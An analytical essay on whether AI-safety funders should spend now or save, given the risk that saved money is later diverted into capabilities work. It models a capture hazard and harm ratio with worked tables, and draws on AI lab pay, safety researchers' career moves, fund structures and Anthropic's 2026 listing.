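In the Ramsey model, a fund can at worst disappear. If captured money instead does harm, the result for a leak when η is 1 no longer holds, because spending faster leaves less money in the fund to leak and do harm.

The model also assumes that one donor funds the whole cause, or that all its funders coordinate. This doesn't describe a $100 million funder in AI safety, because much larger funders such as Coefficient Giving support the same work. The smaller funder's grants barely change what the next safety dollar achieves, so η no longer matters much to its decision. Opportunity growth, g, is the main influence on the value of its later grants, and it depends mostly on what everyone else does. For this funder, a 3% chance of losing the whole fund is about as bad as losing 3% of it for certain.

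The decision can then be made one dollar at a time. Take a dollar that would do one unit of good if the funder spent it on safety work today, and suppose the funder waits a small fraction of a year, t. If all goes well, the dollar grows by rt and the good that each dollar does grows by gt, so waiting gains about (r + g)t. But there is a chance of λt that capture comes first. The funder then loses the unit of good that the dollar would have done, and the captured dollar also does h units of harm. The expected cost of waiting is λt(1 + h). Dividing both sides by t gives a simple rule:

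keep saving while r + g is greater than λ(1 + h)

The 1 represents the safety work that never happens, and h, the harm ratio, represents the damage that the money does instead. If h is 1, a 3% hazard of capture leads to the same decision as a 6% hazard of losing the money without it doing any damage. A funder who also discounts later results for other reasons, such as the chance that AI arrives before the grant can help, should subtract ρ from the left-hand side.

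Gan finds a similar double effect when a company moves chips from capability research to safety research. The company gains safety knowledge directly, and because its capabilities advance more slowly, that knowledge has more time to grow before each new danger arrives. Capture reverses both effects, so the safety work is lost along with some of that time. But slower progress also has a downside in Gan's analysis, because people spend longer exposed to the danger at each level of capability. This makes h smaller than the lost time alone would suggest.

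The rule leaves out some things that could change whether a funder should spend or save. It assumes that a dollar spent on safety today cannot be captured, although some of the resulting work may later help capabilities. It also assumes that the hazard is constant. If the hazard is about to rise, a funder who could safely save this year may need to spend next year.

### A five-year example

Suppose r + g is 7%, perhaps because shares return 7% a year after inflation and the best safety grants stay as good as they are now. A dollar spent on safety today does one unit of good. If growth compounds continuously and there is no risk of capture, a dollar saved for five years would do 1.42 units.

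At a hazard of 3%, the money has an 86% chance of surviving the five years, which lowers its expected value to 1.22. If captured money does harm, the funder must also subtract 0.17 for each unit of h, counting the harm on the day of capture. The saved dollar is then worth 1.14 if h is 0.5 and 1.06 if h is 1. Waiting is still better, but if h is 1, the advantage for a $100 million fund falls from about $22 million worth of safety work to about $6 million.

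At a hazard of 10%, saved money has a 61% chance of escaping capture. Saving is a mistake even if captured money does no harm, because a saved dollar is then worth only 0.86 of a dollar spent now. That value falls to 0.63 if h is 0.5 and to 0.40 if h is 1. The harm matters more than at lower hazards because capture is more likely.

| Capture hazard per year | h = −0.5 (captured money does some good) | h = 0 (mere loss) | h = 0.5 | h = 1 |
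|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| 3% | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 1.09 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

With r + g at 7%, spending now is better once the hazard passes 7% if h is zero, 4.7% if h is 0.5, and 3.5% if h is 1. If the rates stay constant, the length of the wait affects how much the funder gains or loses but not which choice is better. At Trammell's hazard rate of 0.5%, a captured dollar would have to do 13 times as much harm as a safety dollar does good before capture alone justified spending now. A funder who spends now only because of capture therefore has to believe either that AI money is much less stable than the money in old foundations or that its misuse would be extraordinarily damaging.

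All of these inputs are illustrative, and the 7% is no more certain than the hazard. MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times the original investment in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Even a tenfold return over five years is about 46% a year. At that rate, if g were zero and h were 1, the funder should spend only if the hazard exceeded 23%.

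But a high return can come with a steep fall in what each dollar achieves. Carol N (2026) points out in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that many future donors already own AI shares, so their fortunes would grow at the same time. In one example, a donor's $1 billion would be half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until it has grown to $10 billion, other donors may be giving $1 trillion a year, and the $10 billion would be 1% of the total. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding, waiting cuts it by 98%. In that case r + g is far below zero, and the funder should spend now even with no risk of capture.

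AI shares could also crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One respondent relayed Claude's estimate of 10% and said they would have guessed higher.

### How much harm does a captured dollar do?

Most captured money would do little to speed up AI, because the industry already has so much. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the AI-safety group Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant. Another $36 million would transform a group of that size but make little difference to Anthropic. It might make no difference if the company has already decided how much to raise, because the captured money may then replace another investor's.

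The value of h depends on how much captured money speeds up AI and what the lost time is worth. As a rough illustration, suppose the AI industry spends $600 billion a year on development. It would spend $140 million, the value of the $100 million fund after five years at 7%, in about two hours. If progress keeps pace with spending, capturing the whole fund would bring dangerous AI forward by about two hours. A funder who would pay $200 million in safety grants to delay such AI by a day should value those two hours at about $17 million, which makes h about 0.12. A funder who would pay $2 billion for the same delay should put h at about 1.2, even if both agree on how much the money speeds up AI.

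Forecasters have estimated the effect of a much larger change than the capture of one fund. In late November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the AI Futures Project's model estimated this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters thought this slightly too low. If a six-week delay at a leading company moves the date by days, one captured fund would probably move it by much less. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, whereas captured money could pay for research as well as training.

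In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Krym (2026) quotes Amodei calling the six weeks "very substantial". Amodei's reason was that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters can both be right, because a delay that hardly affects when dangerous AI arrives may still affect who builds it first. A funder who thinks it matters a great deal which company leads should therefore care which company captures the money. A dollar that helps a reckless company overtake a careful one could do more harm than the calculation in hours suggests.

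Gan's model offers some indirect evidence that the lost time may matter less than the lost safety work. In one version, a company that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. Moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance to 51%. The best policy Gan tested that also took chips from capability research lowered it by less than one more percentage point. But the model limits how much service customers can lose and how long any capability can be delayed, so it leaves little room for a long slowdown to help. It also concerns how a company divides its chips, a much bigger decision than where one donor's dollar goes.

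Early grants, such as Open Philanthropy's to OpenAI, may have sped up AI far more than the same sums would today. They are therefore a poor guide to h for a fund that someone might capture in 2029, when the leading companies will probably have many other sources of money.

Some savings could still do a lot of harm if captured. The holder might use them to start a company around a promising method that larger developers had ignored, or to hire a safety group's best researchers for capabilities work. A funder should therefore consider where captured money would probably go. A holder who buys a few more shares in a huge company poses less danger than one who wants to found a laboratory.

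Because h compares the harm done by a captured dollar with the good done by a safety dollar, it can rise even if captured money does no more harm than before. If new donors fill every promising safety group's budget, for example, another grant will achieve less, and h will rise. The same can happen within one very large fund, because its last safety dollar does less good as its grants grow, while each captured dollar may do as much damage as ever. For a fund that size, the best share to spend depends on how much money it has, unlike in the simple Ramsey rule.

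### When captured money does good

People who trust a safety-minded AI company will often put h below zero. In the essay announcing the delay, which Lifland quotes, Amodei argues that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that AI has great benefits, that it can be built safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. On that view, a dollar that keeps a careful American company ahead may reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. It would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. For someone who agrees, the same dollar leaves safety researchers with less of the time they need.

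Much of this disagreement is about how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks Anthropic looks great to people who believe the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods. If the problems are much harder than that, he thinks the outlook is grim whoever is in charge. A donor who holds the first view could see money for Anthropic as a partial substitute for a safety grant. A donor who believes the problems are much harder might think the company's good intentions make little difference to the harm.

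The same dispute affects how people judge researchers' job changes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving the funder, where he had studied the risks of advanced AI, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Someone who trusts Anthropic could count this as a gain for safety, because his work would have more influence there. A critic could count it as a loss, because the work also improves a product whose sales pay for the next model.

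Putting a number on h makes it easier to see what such people disagree about. Suppose two funders both expect r + g to be 7% and the hazard to be 10%. One thinks a captured dollar does half as much harm as a safety dollar does good, so saving is worth 0.63 and she should spend now. The other thinks a captured dollar does half as much good as a safety dollar, so saving is worth 1.09 and he should wait. The calculation shows that they disagree only about what frontier development does to the world, so they can look for evidence on that rather than arguing about whether donors can trust each other or whether patience is a virtue.

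A funder who trusts Anthropic but still prefers to make safety grants should put h between −1 and zero. If h were −1, a captured dollar would do as much good as a safety dollar, so capture would be no loss. If h were below −1, frontier development would be the better cause, and the funder ought to support it directly instead of waiting for capture. With h between −1 and zero, capture is still a loss, but a smaller one than if h were zero.

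Many funders will be unsure which side is right, but they can use a probability-weighted average of h because the saving rule is linear in h. Someone who gives a 60% chance to h being 1 and a 40% chance to its being −1 should use 0.2, and stop saving when the hazard passes about 5.8%, with r + g still at 7%. The average should cover only the situations in which capture would happen. Captured money will tend to do less harm than a funder would guess today if holders turn to frontier development mainly when good evidence shows that it is safer than they thought, and more harm if they turn to it mainly when AI shares are soaring and companies are cutting corners to keep up.

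## Does the risk grow as AI becomes more lucrative?

The capture hazard probably changes with the AI industry, although the saving rule assumes it is constant. The industry pays far better than it did when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017. But higher pay doesn't settle whether the hazard has grown, because AI companies now compete fiercely for people and have almost no use for a donor's money.

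### What crossing over pays

According to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its staff in the third quarter of 2026, an average of $106,920 per employee per month. At that rate, nearly $1.3 million a year per employee, the $36 million grant that supports Redwood Research would pay for 28 people for one year.

Pay has also risen quickly. OpenAI's London staff received an average of £2.3 million in 2025, up from £1.1 million in 2024, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Guardian. A safety nonprofit would have had to raise each salary by £1.2 million to keep the gap from widening, which very few can have done.

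These averages cover everyone from researchers to sales staff, and the best-paid researchers earn much more. Some of the most famous offers are doubtful, though. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered leading researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on AI pay, notes that a co-founder of Anthropic confirmed the offers, while Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

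AI companies could afford to offer staff even more. Anthropic's staff cost more than twice its revenue in 2023 but only 15% of it in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026). What rivals offer therefore limits pay much more than what the company can afford. About two-thirds of the pay at both Anthropic and OpenAI's London office comes as shares, so the value of that pay rises and falls with the value of the company.

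### Safety companies with investors

A researcher who wants to build safe AI can now raise billions of dollars to do it. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the start-up Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to develop AI that is safe and smarter than people. The company had no revenue when Fortune (2025) reported that investors were about to value it at more than $30 billion, up from $5 billion five months earlier. Google's parent company and the chipmaker Nvidia had invested by April 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*.

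Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, according to Seetharaman (2026, *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever’s AI startup, source says*). That is about five times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. Safe Superintelligence still had no product, but it expected the money to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*).

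The company set out to build AI from the start and its known backers are ordinary investors, so this isn't capture. But it does show what a respected researcher gives up by staying at a nonprofit. It also shows that investors set the terms. Nvidia profits when AI companies buy more chips, so a founder who depends on its money would find it awkward to conclude that the safe course is to train fewer models.

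Customers add a different pressure. Anthropic's revenue reached $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, thirteen times as much as a year earlier. A company selling that much loses a lot of money whenever it holds back a model, and its rivals may keep the customers who leave.

### Does money change what people believe?

The arguments for joining the race to build advanced AI, such as the claim that careful people should build it first, were made before salaries became so large. A person with a million-dollar job offer has more reason to want these arguments to be true, even though rising share prices are not evidence for them.

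As AI becomes more lucrative, arguments for developing it quickly become easier to find in respectable places. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as making self-improving AI the core of its business plan and warning that the company will lose to rivals without it. The prospectus mentions the risk to human survival only briefly. A new employee or shareholder can thus absorb the case for speed as ordinary business sense without weighing it against the case for caution.

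However, a prospectus is weak evidence of what a company's staff believe, because lawyers write it to sell shares and warn investors about commercial risks. Mowshowitz also took the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, but a month later the company delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks. Not everyone who takes the money adopts the argument, either. In October 2026 a safety leader at OpenAI resigned, calling the company's culture broken and saying that AI companies were not nearly careful enough.

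No study has tracked the same people's views on AI risk before and after they received a large offer, so the claim that pay changes beliefs rests on what is known about people in general. That is a good reason to suspect the effect exists, but we can't tell from it whether the effect adds a tenth of a percentage point to the hazard or ten points.

### Where safety researchers go

Career data should show whether people are moving from safety to capabilities work more often, and the best data covers MATS, a fellowship that trains AI-safety researchers. Of the 72 former fellows who described their current work in a 2024 survey, about 78% were doing safety research, at least half of them in a job and the rest independently. One person (1.4%) was working on capabilities.

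That single case is consistent with any true share up to about 7.5%, even if the 72 were typical. They may not have been, because 54% of the alumni didn't reply, and people who have left a field are probably less likely to answer questions about it.

A later count used the public profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, rather than their replies. It found that about 4.5% of them, or around 30 people, worked at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams. If the alumni had finished their fellowships two years earlier on average, about 2.3% would have crossed over each year. Some of the 30 may do policy or security work, though, and others may have planned to join an AI company all along.

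The rise from 1.4% to 4.5% can't show a trend because the two figures use different definitions and cover different groups of people. *Where do MATS alumni go?* has newer data, from 123 people who answered a survey in the third quarter of 2025, but it warns that engaged and successful alumni are heavily overrepresented.

Low figures may also reflect a shortage of job offers. Most of the fellows who stayed on at MATS after its spring 2024 programme hoped to work at a frontier company, many presumably on safety. By the end of that year, MATS had found no clear case of any of them getting such a job. Anthropic grew to five times its size between the end of 2024 and September 2026. If a lack of vacancies held people back, more of them will have joined frontier companies since.

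### Why the risk to money may be falling

Frontier companies used to need donors, as OpenAI did in 2017. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to list its shares and still had $131 billion of it. The listing then raised a record sum, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). With that much cash, Anthropic has little reason to seek money from a safety foundation.

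A holder can still buy AI shares without being asked. But once a company has listed, most buyers get their shares from other investors, so the company receives nothing directly. A foundation that moves its savings into AI shares today is taking a worrying step, but it funds much less frontier development than Anthropic's early investors did. The harm ratio could therefore fall even if the hazard rises.

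New start-ups need cash, but Safe Superintelligence raised plenty without relying on charity. Philanthropic money matters most to founders whom ordinary investors turn down, and there are few such founders in a boom.

Donors also understand the companies better now. Someone who gave to OpenAI in 2016 might have expected a research charity, but anyone who buys Anthropic's shares today knows it is a business. This should reduce capture by accident, where a donor misjudges what the money will do, but it doesn't prevent capture by choice, where a holder knows what an AI company does and decides to support it.

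Outside scrutiny has the same limit. A rich person who had only intended to fund safety work can put the money into an AI start-up without asking a regulator or telling a reporter. A charity that wants to become a company, by contrast, can expect attention from regulators, as OpenAI's dealings with two attorneys general showed, and from journalists, who follow such changes closely. Public companies must also disclose facts that private ones can hide.

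There is less evidence that donors have learned to protect themselves. The lessons from OpenAI and Epoch are to write down a gift's purpose and avoid paying too far ahead, but nobody has counted how many grant agreements now do this. Encouragingly, some holders commit early. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has matched donations by its first employees three to one, and that about half its staff take part in donation matching. Once the money belongs to a charity, an employee who changes their mind can't invest it in a friend's start-up.

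### Money and people can move in opposite directions

This evidence suggests that capabilities work draws money away from safety less strongly than it did in OpenAI's early years, but draws people away more strongly. If an AI company hires the director of a foundation that is saving its funds, the foundation keeps the money, although the new director may have other plans for it. If the company hires the researchers the foundation meant to support, the foundation still has its savings but can achieve less with them.

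In the second case, the loss lowers opportunity growth, g. Suppose competition from AI companies makes safety researchers 5% more expensive each year, with nothing to offset it. If r + g was 7% before, it drops to about 2%. With h at 0.5, saving stops being worthwhile at a hazard of 1.3% instead of 4.7%. A funder could be right to spend now because of competition for researchers, even if the chance of losing the money itself is small.

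High pay attracts researchers more reliably than it keeps them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes a small group of researchers who move between companies with different missions and cultures, despite enormous pay and computing resources. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures the article cites. One researcher with a reported package of more than $1 billion left Meta after a year. A safety group with interesting work may therefore be able to attract a few people back.

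In the same figures, the median research employee at Anthropic has only 0.8 years of service, which could be due to fast hiring rather than rapid turnover. Its research staff grew by about 150% in a year, so even if nobody had left, 60% of them would have been there for less than a year.

Sanders and Schneier argue in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad* (2026) that scientific institutions should stop competing for star researchers and build collaborative organisations around a mission. For a safety funder, that is probably better than bidding against Anthropic. It works only if good researchers care more about the mission than about a salary several times higher, and some of them will.

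Companies could also have less reason to hire most safety researchers away as AI improves. According to one forecast from within the field, safety talent will be scarce for only another 12 to 18 months, because AI can do a growing share of a junior researcher's work. Companies might then pay even more for the few researchers whose judgement they still needed.

### A hazard that rises

Suppose the pull on money does strengthen, and the capture hazard starts at 2% and grows continuously at 30% a year. Because the growth compounds, each year's figure is about 35% higher than the last. After t years the hazard is:

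λ(t) = 2% × e^(0.3t)

With r + g at 7% and h at 0.5, saving pays as long as λ is below 7% ÷ 1.5, or 4.7%. Setting the two equal gives the date to stop:

t = ln(4.67 ÷ 2) ÷ 0.3 ≈ 2.8 years

There is an 8.5% chance that someone will have captured the money by then. The table gives the expected value of waiting for different lengths of time, where a dollar granted today is worth 1.00.

| Years of waiting | Hazard at that point | Chance of capture so far | Value of a saved dollar |
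|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 1.04 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 5.3% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 1.07 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 14.3% | 1.05 |
| 5 | 9.0% | 20.7% | 1.00 |

A funder with $100 million who stops saving at the right moment gains the equivalent of about $7 million in safety work. Stopping a year early or late costs only one or two cents on the dollar, but waiting the full five years eliminates the gain.

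The date depends heavily on the starting hazard. The funder can wait about five years if the hazard starts at 1%, but only six months if it starts at 4%. Since nobody has a reliable estimate of today's hazard, a funder shouldn't put much faith in the figure of 2.8 years. The example is more useful for showing that moderate growth in a small risk can turn a good reason to save into a good reason to spend before the end of the decade.

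### A hazard that is about to fall

The stopping rule compares the gain and the loss from waiting a moment longer. This works when the hazard keeps rising, because once the loss exceeds the gain, it always will. If the hazard is about to fall, waiting may bring a short period of net losses followed by a long period of net gains, so the funder has to weigh the gains and losses over the whole period.

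Let S(t) be the chance that the money has escaped capture until time t. The value of waiting until time T is:

V(T) = e^((r + g)T) × S(T) − h ∫₀ᵀ λ(t) × e^((r + g)t) × S(t) dt

The first part is the good that the money does if it survives. The second adds up the harm it would do if someone captured it at any point along the way. The stopping rule finds the moment when V stops changing. V is at a peak then if the hazard is rising through 4.7%, but if the hazard is falling through 4.7%, V is at its lowest point and it is the worst time to stop saving.

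Suppose the hazard is 8% this year, at the height of a boom, and drops to 1% next year because of a market crash or a law that makes safety funds harder to divert. Under the simple rule, the funder would spend today, since 8% is well above 4.7%. But a saved dollar, though worth only 0.95 after one year, is worth 1.20 after five.

If the drop never comes and the hazard stays at 8%, five years of waiting leaves only 0.76. The choice depends on how likely the drop is and how fast the funder can react. A funder who can check after a year, and grant everything immediately if the hazard hasn't dropped, should wait if the drop is at least 20% likely. A funder who can't act until the five years are up should wait only if the drop is at least about 55% likely.

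Waiting for a crash is worse than waiting for a law, because a crash may also shrink the fund. If the savings lose a fifth of their value in the same crash that ends the temptation, a saved dollar is worth only 0.95 after five years, and the funder would have done better to spend at the start. Funders who hold their savings in AI shares are especially exposed.

### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

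For a few weeks in late 2026, investors found AI much less attractive. A sell-off wiped $2.5 trillion from the value of technology companies, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*. Anthropic had been aiming for a $1.5 trillion valuation and expected to raise up to $100 billion. By November 6, it seemed the company might have to accept a lower price, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*.

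The listing still went ahead and set its record. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, when American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Even after the 8.5% drop on the second day, they were about 7% above the IPO price.

Some companies also kept hiring. A week after the worst of the sell-off, the AI start-up Serval was offering engineers a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday as it tried to fill 100 jobs, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). This is only one start-up's offer, and $30,000 is trivial compared with the pay at a frontier company, but it suggests that employers hadn't yet decided the boom was over.

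The episode was therefore a poor test of a less lucrative period, because building AI stayed extremely lucrative throughout. It was also too short for most staff to respond. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but many must wait until spring 2027 to sell or donate most of the rest. Few could act on what they thought about their fortunes in November, and there are no figures yet on whether fewer safety researchers moved to capabilities work.

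A longer slump might affect pay more. 宁 argues that pay for top researchers depends on how much cash the largest technology companies have available. Their spending on data centres and chips should pass $700 billion in 2026, and Amazon's was about to exceed the cash its business brings in. If these companies had to cut back just as lenders became wary, pay could fall quickly.

A crash in AI investment would reduce the temptation for safety researchers to move to capabilities work, but it might increase the risk that safety funds are spent on that work. A start-up that can't find investors has a strong reason to approach safety donors and describe its work as safety research. The donors might be sympathetic, particularly if the founders were friends whose company would otherwise have to close. AI companies could then compete less for researchers and more for charitable funds than they do now.

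### Telling a rising hazard from a falling one

Funders need signs of rising risk that change earlier than the number of captures. If 100 separate funds faced the rising hazard in the example, about two would be captured in the first year and four in the third. A difference that small could easily be chance, and the 2.8 years would be over by the time it became clear.

| What to watch | Sign of a rising hazard | Sign of a falling hazard |
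|---|---|---|
| Each year's graduates of safety fellowships, two years on | A growing share work on capabilities | The share stays flat or falls while AI companies keep hiring |
| Pay for similar researchers at AI companies and nonprofits, with shares at current prices | The gap widens | The gap narrows for more than a few months |
| AI company staff after they can sell freely in 2027 | Money they had meant for safety goes into new AI companies | They give what they said they would |
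| Safety-minded start-ups that take outside investment | They drop limits they had set themselves when the limits become costly | They keep those limits and lose some business |
| Charities that depart from a gift's written purpose | They keep the money | Donors or regulators recover it |

The third row will probably be the most informative, because so many people will become free to sell at about the same time. It would help to ask them privately now what they plan to give and to which causes, then compare their answers with what they do. Without a record of their earlier plans, it will be hard to tell someone who dropped a plan to fund safety work from someone who never had one.

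Researchers should also follow each year's new holders separately. Suppose half of all holders have a constant 1% annual hazard of capture and the other half a constant 10%. The average starts at 5.5%, but the riskier holders tend to be captured sooner, so after ten years the average among those who remain is about 3.6%. The risk would seem to be falling even though it had not changed for any remaining holder.

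## Does it matter who holds the saved money, and in what assets?

The capture hazard probably differs between a donor with a brokerage account and a foundation with trustees and a charter, because the donor can change their mind and spend everything quickly, while trustees have to persuade one another first. The choice of assets also matters, because savings in AI shares rise and fall in value with the industry that safety work is supposed to keep in check.

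### Five places where money can wait

| Where the money waits | Who could redirect it | What would stop them | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The donor's own account | The donor | Conscience and reputation | Drift or capture, and collapse if the donor's business fails |
| A donor-advised fund | The donor, who advises on grants | Grants can go only to charities | Drift |
| An independent foundation | The trustees | The charter, charity law and the state attorney general | Slow drift |
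| A fund controlled by an AI company | The company's directors | Rules the company has set for itself, and publicity | Capture, and collapse if the company fails |
| A grantee's runway | The grantee's leaders | The grant agreement | Capture after a change of plan |

Money in a donor's own account is the easiest to capture, since the donor can put it into an AI start-up without breaking any rule. The drift rate of roughly 10% a year for individuals is most relevant to this money. But a donor's own account is also the most flexible place to keep money, because a private person can pay for lobbying and political campaigns, which American charities can do only a little or not at all.

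A gift to a donor-advised fund can't be taken back, but the donor still advises on grants and may come to favour a nonprofit that builds AI. Because the gift is permanent, it can also prevent donors from acting when they change their minds for good reasons. One donor put a large part of their wealth into such a fund and decided within a year that the best opportunities weren't charities.

Anthropic works with several providers of these accounts, including Daffy. Daffy's chief executive told Pollard that he expects people in AI to give sooner than earlier generations of donors did. He has a commercial interest in promoting the accounts, but if he is right, the money will be exposed to drift for less time.

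An independent foundation is harder to raid, though its aims can change greatly over several decades. When Founders Pledge (2020) asked for examples of long-lived funds, readers offered the Ford Foundation as a warning. Edsel Ford founded it in 1936, and it became the world's largest philanthropy after he and his father, Henry, died and left it a large block of non-voting shares in the Ford Motor Company. The foundation later sold its Ford shares and became known for supporting liberal causes, which dismayed conservatives who thought Henry Ford would have hated those causes.

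Selling its Ford Motor shares freed the Ford Foundation from any need to protect the company, but that independence also let it drift from the family's aims. Similarly, trustees with no ties to an AI company are better placed to fund its critics, but an AI-safety donor has less control over what else they fund.

The industrialist John Olin had the Ford Foundation's example in mind when he decided that his own conservative foundation, which closed in 2005, should not last forever. An AI-safety donor who expects the most important decisions about AI within a decade or two would lose very little by setting a similar end date, and new trustees would have less time to change course.

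Runway is the least protected of the charitable options, because a grantee's leaders can often change their plans without asking anyone. Epoch is an example of how this can worry donors. A funder can reduce the risk by paying in instalments, but the unpaid money is then exposed to any risks on the funder's side.

### A fund designed to wait

Founders Pledge proposed a fund that would invest by default, possibly for centuries. Its managers would make a grant only if there was a strong case that it would do more good than keeping the money invested. Reasons to spend could include a sharp rise in the risk of expropriation or an extraordinary opportunity that nobody else would fund. To limit drift, the fund might become a separate legal entity with a fixed moral objective. Carefully chosen trustees would guard the objective, update the strategy and arrange their own succession.

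The draft objective was to provide "maximum benefit to all sentient beings", wherever and whenever they live. It would protect well against trustees who stop caring about future generations, but poorly against capture. A trustee who came to believe that powerful AI would end disease could fund a frontier developer and sincerely claim to be following the objective, because their moral aims would not have changed. One reader of the proposal suggested investing in start-ups, including ones working on AI safety, which could easily lead a patient fund to own part of an AI developer.

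A fund for AI safety could state its purpose more narrowly and forbid grants to, or investments in, companies that train frontier models. But a strict ban would prevent the trustees from funding the best safety research in 2029 if it had to happen inside such a company. The trustees could instead be allowed to make exceptions, provided that someone outside the fund who owns no AI shares agrees to each one.

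Founders Pledge put the idea into practice in 2021 by launching the Patient Philanthropy Fund. Five years is too short to test a design meant to last for centuries, and the fund isn't dedicated to AI safety. Its main lesson for safety donors is that a fund's founders need to write down at the start which changes of belief its trustees may act on, as well as which values they must keep.

### When splitting the money helps

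A donor could also divide $100 million among four holders, so that no single holder's change of mind can redirect all of it. Suppose each holder has a 10% chance of being captured while the money is saved. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 0.01%. The average loss is still $10 million, but the field is almost certain to keep some of the money, which matters because the first dollars in a field usually do the most good.

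Now suppose that 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared cause, such as a persuasive argument or a soaring share price that sways all four holders. The chance of losing everything is then about 8%, hardly better than the 10% with one holder. The donor would need four sets of trustees and pay four sets of legal fees for very little extra protection.

Splitting the money among four holders can increase the danger if a quarter of it is enough to start a reckless new company. If each holder independently has a 10% chance of being captured, the chance that at least one of the four is captured is 34%, compared with 10% for a single holder. The case for splitting is therefore strongest when captured money would buy a few more shares in a huge company, and weakest when a small sum could start a new developer.

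The field has relied heavily on one holder. In early 2025, more than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna through what is now Coefficient Giving, and many groups got about 80% of their budgets from that funder. Around the same time, the couple's foundation stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks and research on whether AI systems might be sentient. The foundation may have had good reasons, and none of this was capture, but it shows how one holder's decision can affect many groups at once.

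Wealthy Anthropic staff will increase the number of holders, but they work for the same company and own its shares. Many may also ask the same people for advice. One grantmaker recently estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI-safety grants. If 50 donors follow the same three advisers, those advisers could redirect most of the money by changing their minds.

A donor looking for independent holders should therefore prefer people who made their money in different industries, live in different countries and disagree about which dangers are worst. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity that funds research on wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He expects mid-sized donors to be especially important. Such donors may agree less often than members of a committee would, but that makes them less likely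 to all drift in the same direction.

### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Each of its seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The 80% they have pledged was worth $112 billion at the listing price, or 14 times what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014.

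That figure can change quickly. In late October, Lichtenberg valued each co-founder's stake at $14 billion. At the listing price, each stake was worth about $20 billion. On paper, the pledged sum grew by roughly $34 billion in less than a month, although nobody had given anything away or promised a larger share.

Most of this wealth is still held by its owners, and only their conscience and reputation protect it. Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. If their capture hazard were 5% a year, waiting five months would put about 2% of the money at risk. The share price is a much bigger risk over those months, as its swings in the first two days of trading showed.

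The company matches employees' gifts of shares with additional Class N shares. The match rewards employees for moving shares out of their own accounts, but it doesn't determine which causes they choose. At least one co-founder will soon donate to a savings programme for American children, according to the US Treasury secretary.

The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund is a separate plan. If stockholders approve, it will get 5% of the company's shares, worth $75 billion at the listing valuation. Anthropic says its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline. If that baseline were the listing valuation, a 50% rise could take the fund from $75 billion to about $158 billion. The fund's value therefore depends more on Anthropic's success than the value of an ordinary shareholder's stake does.

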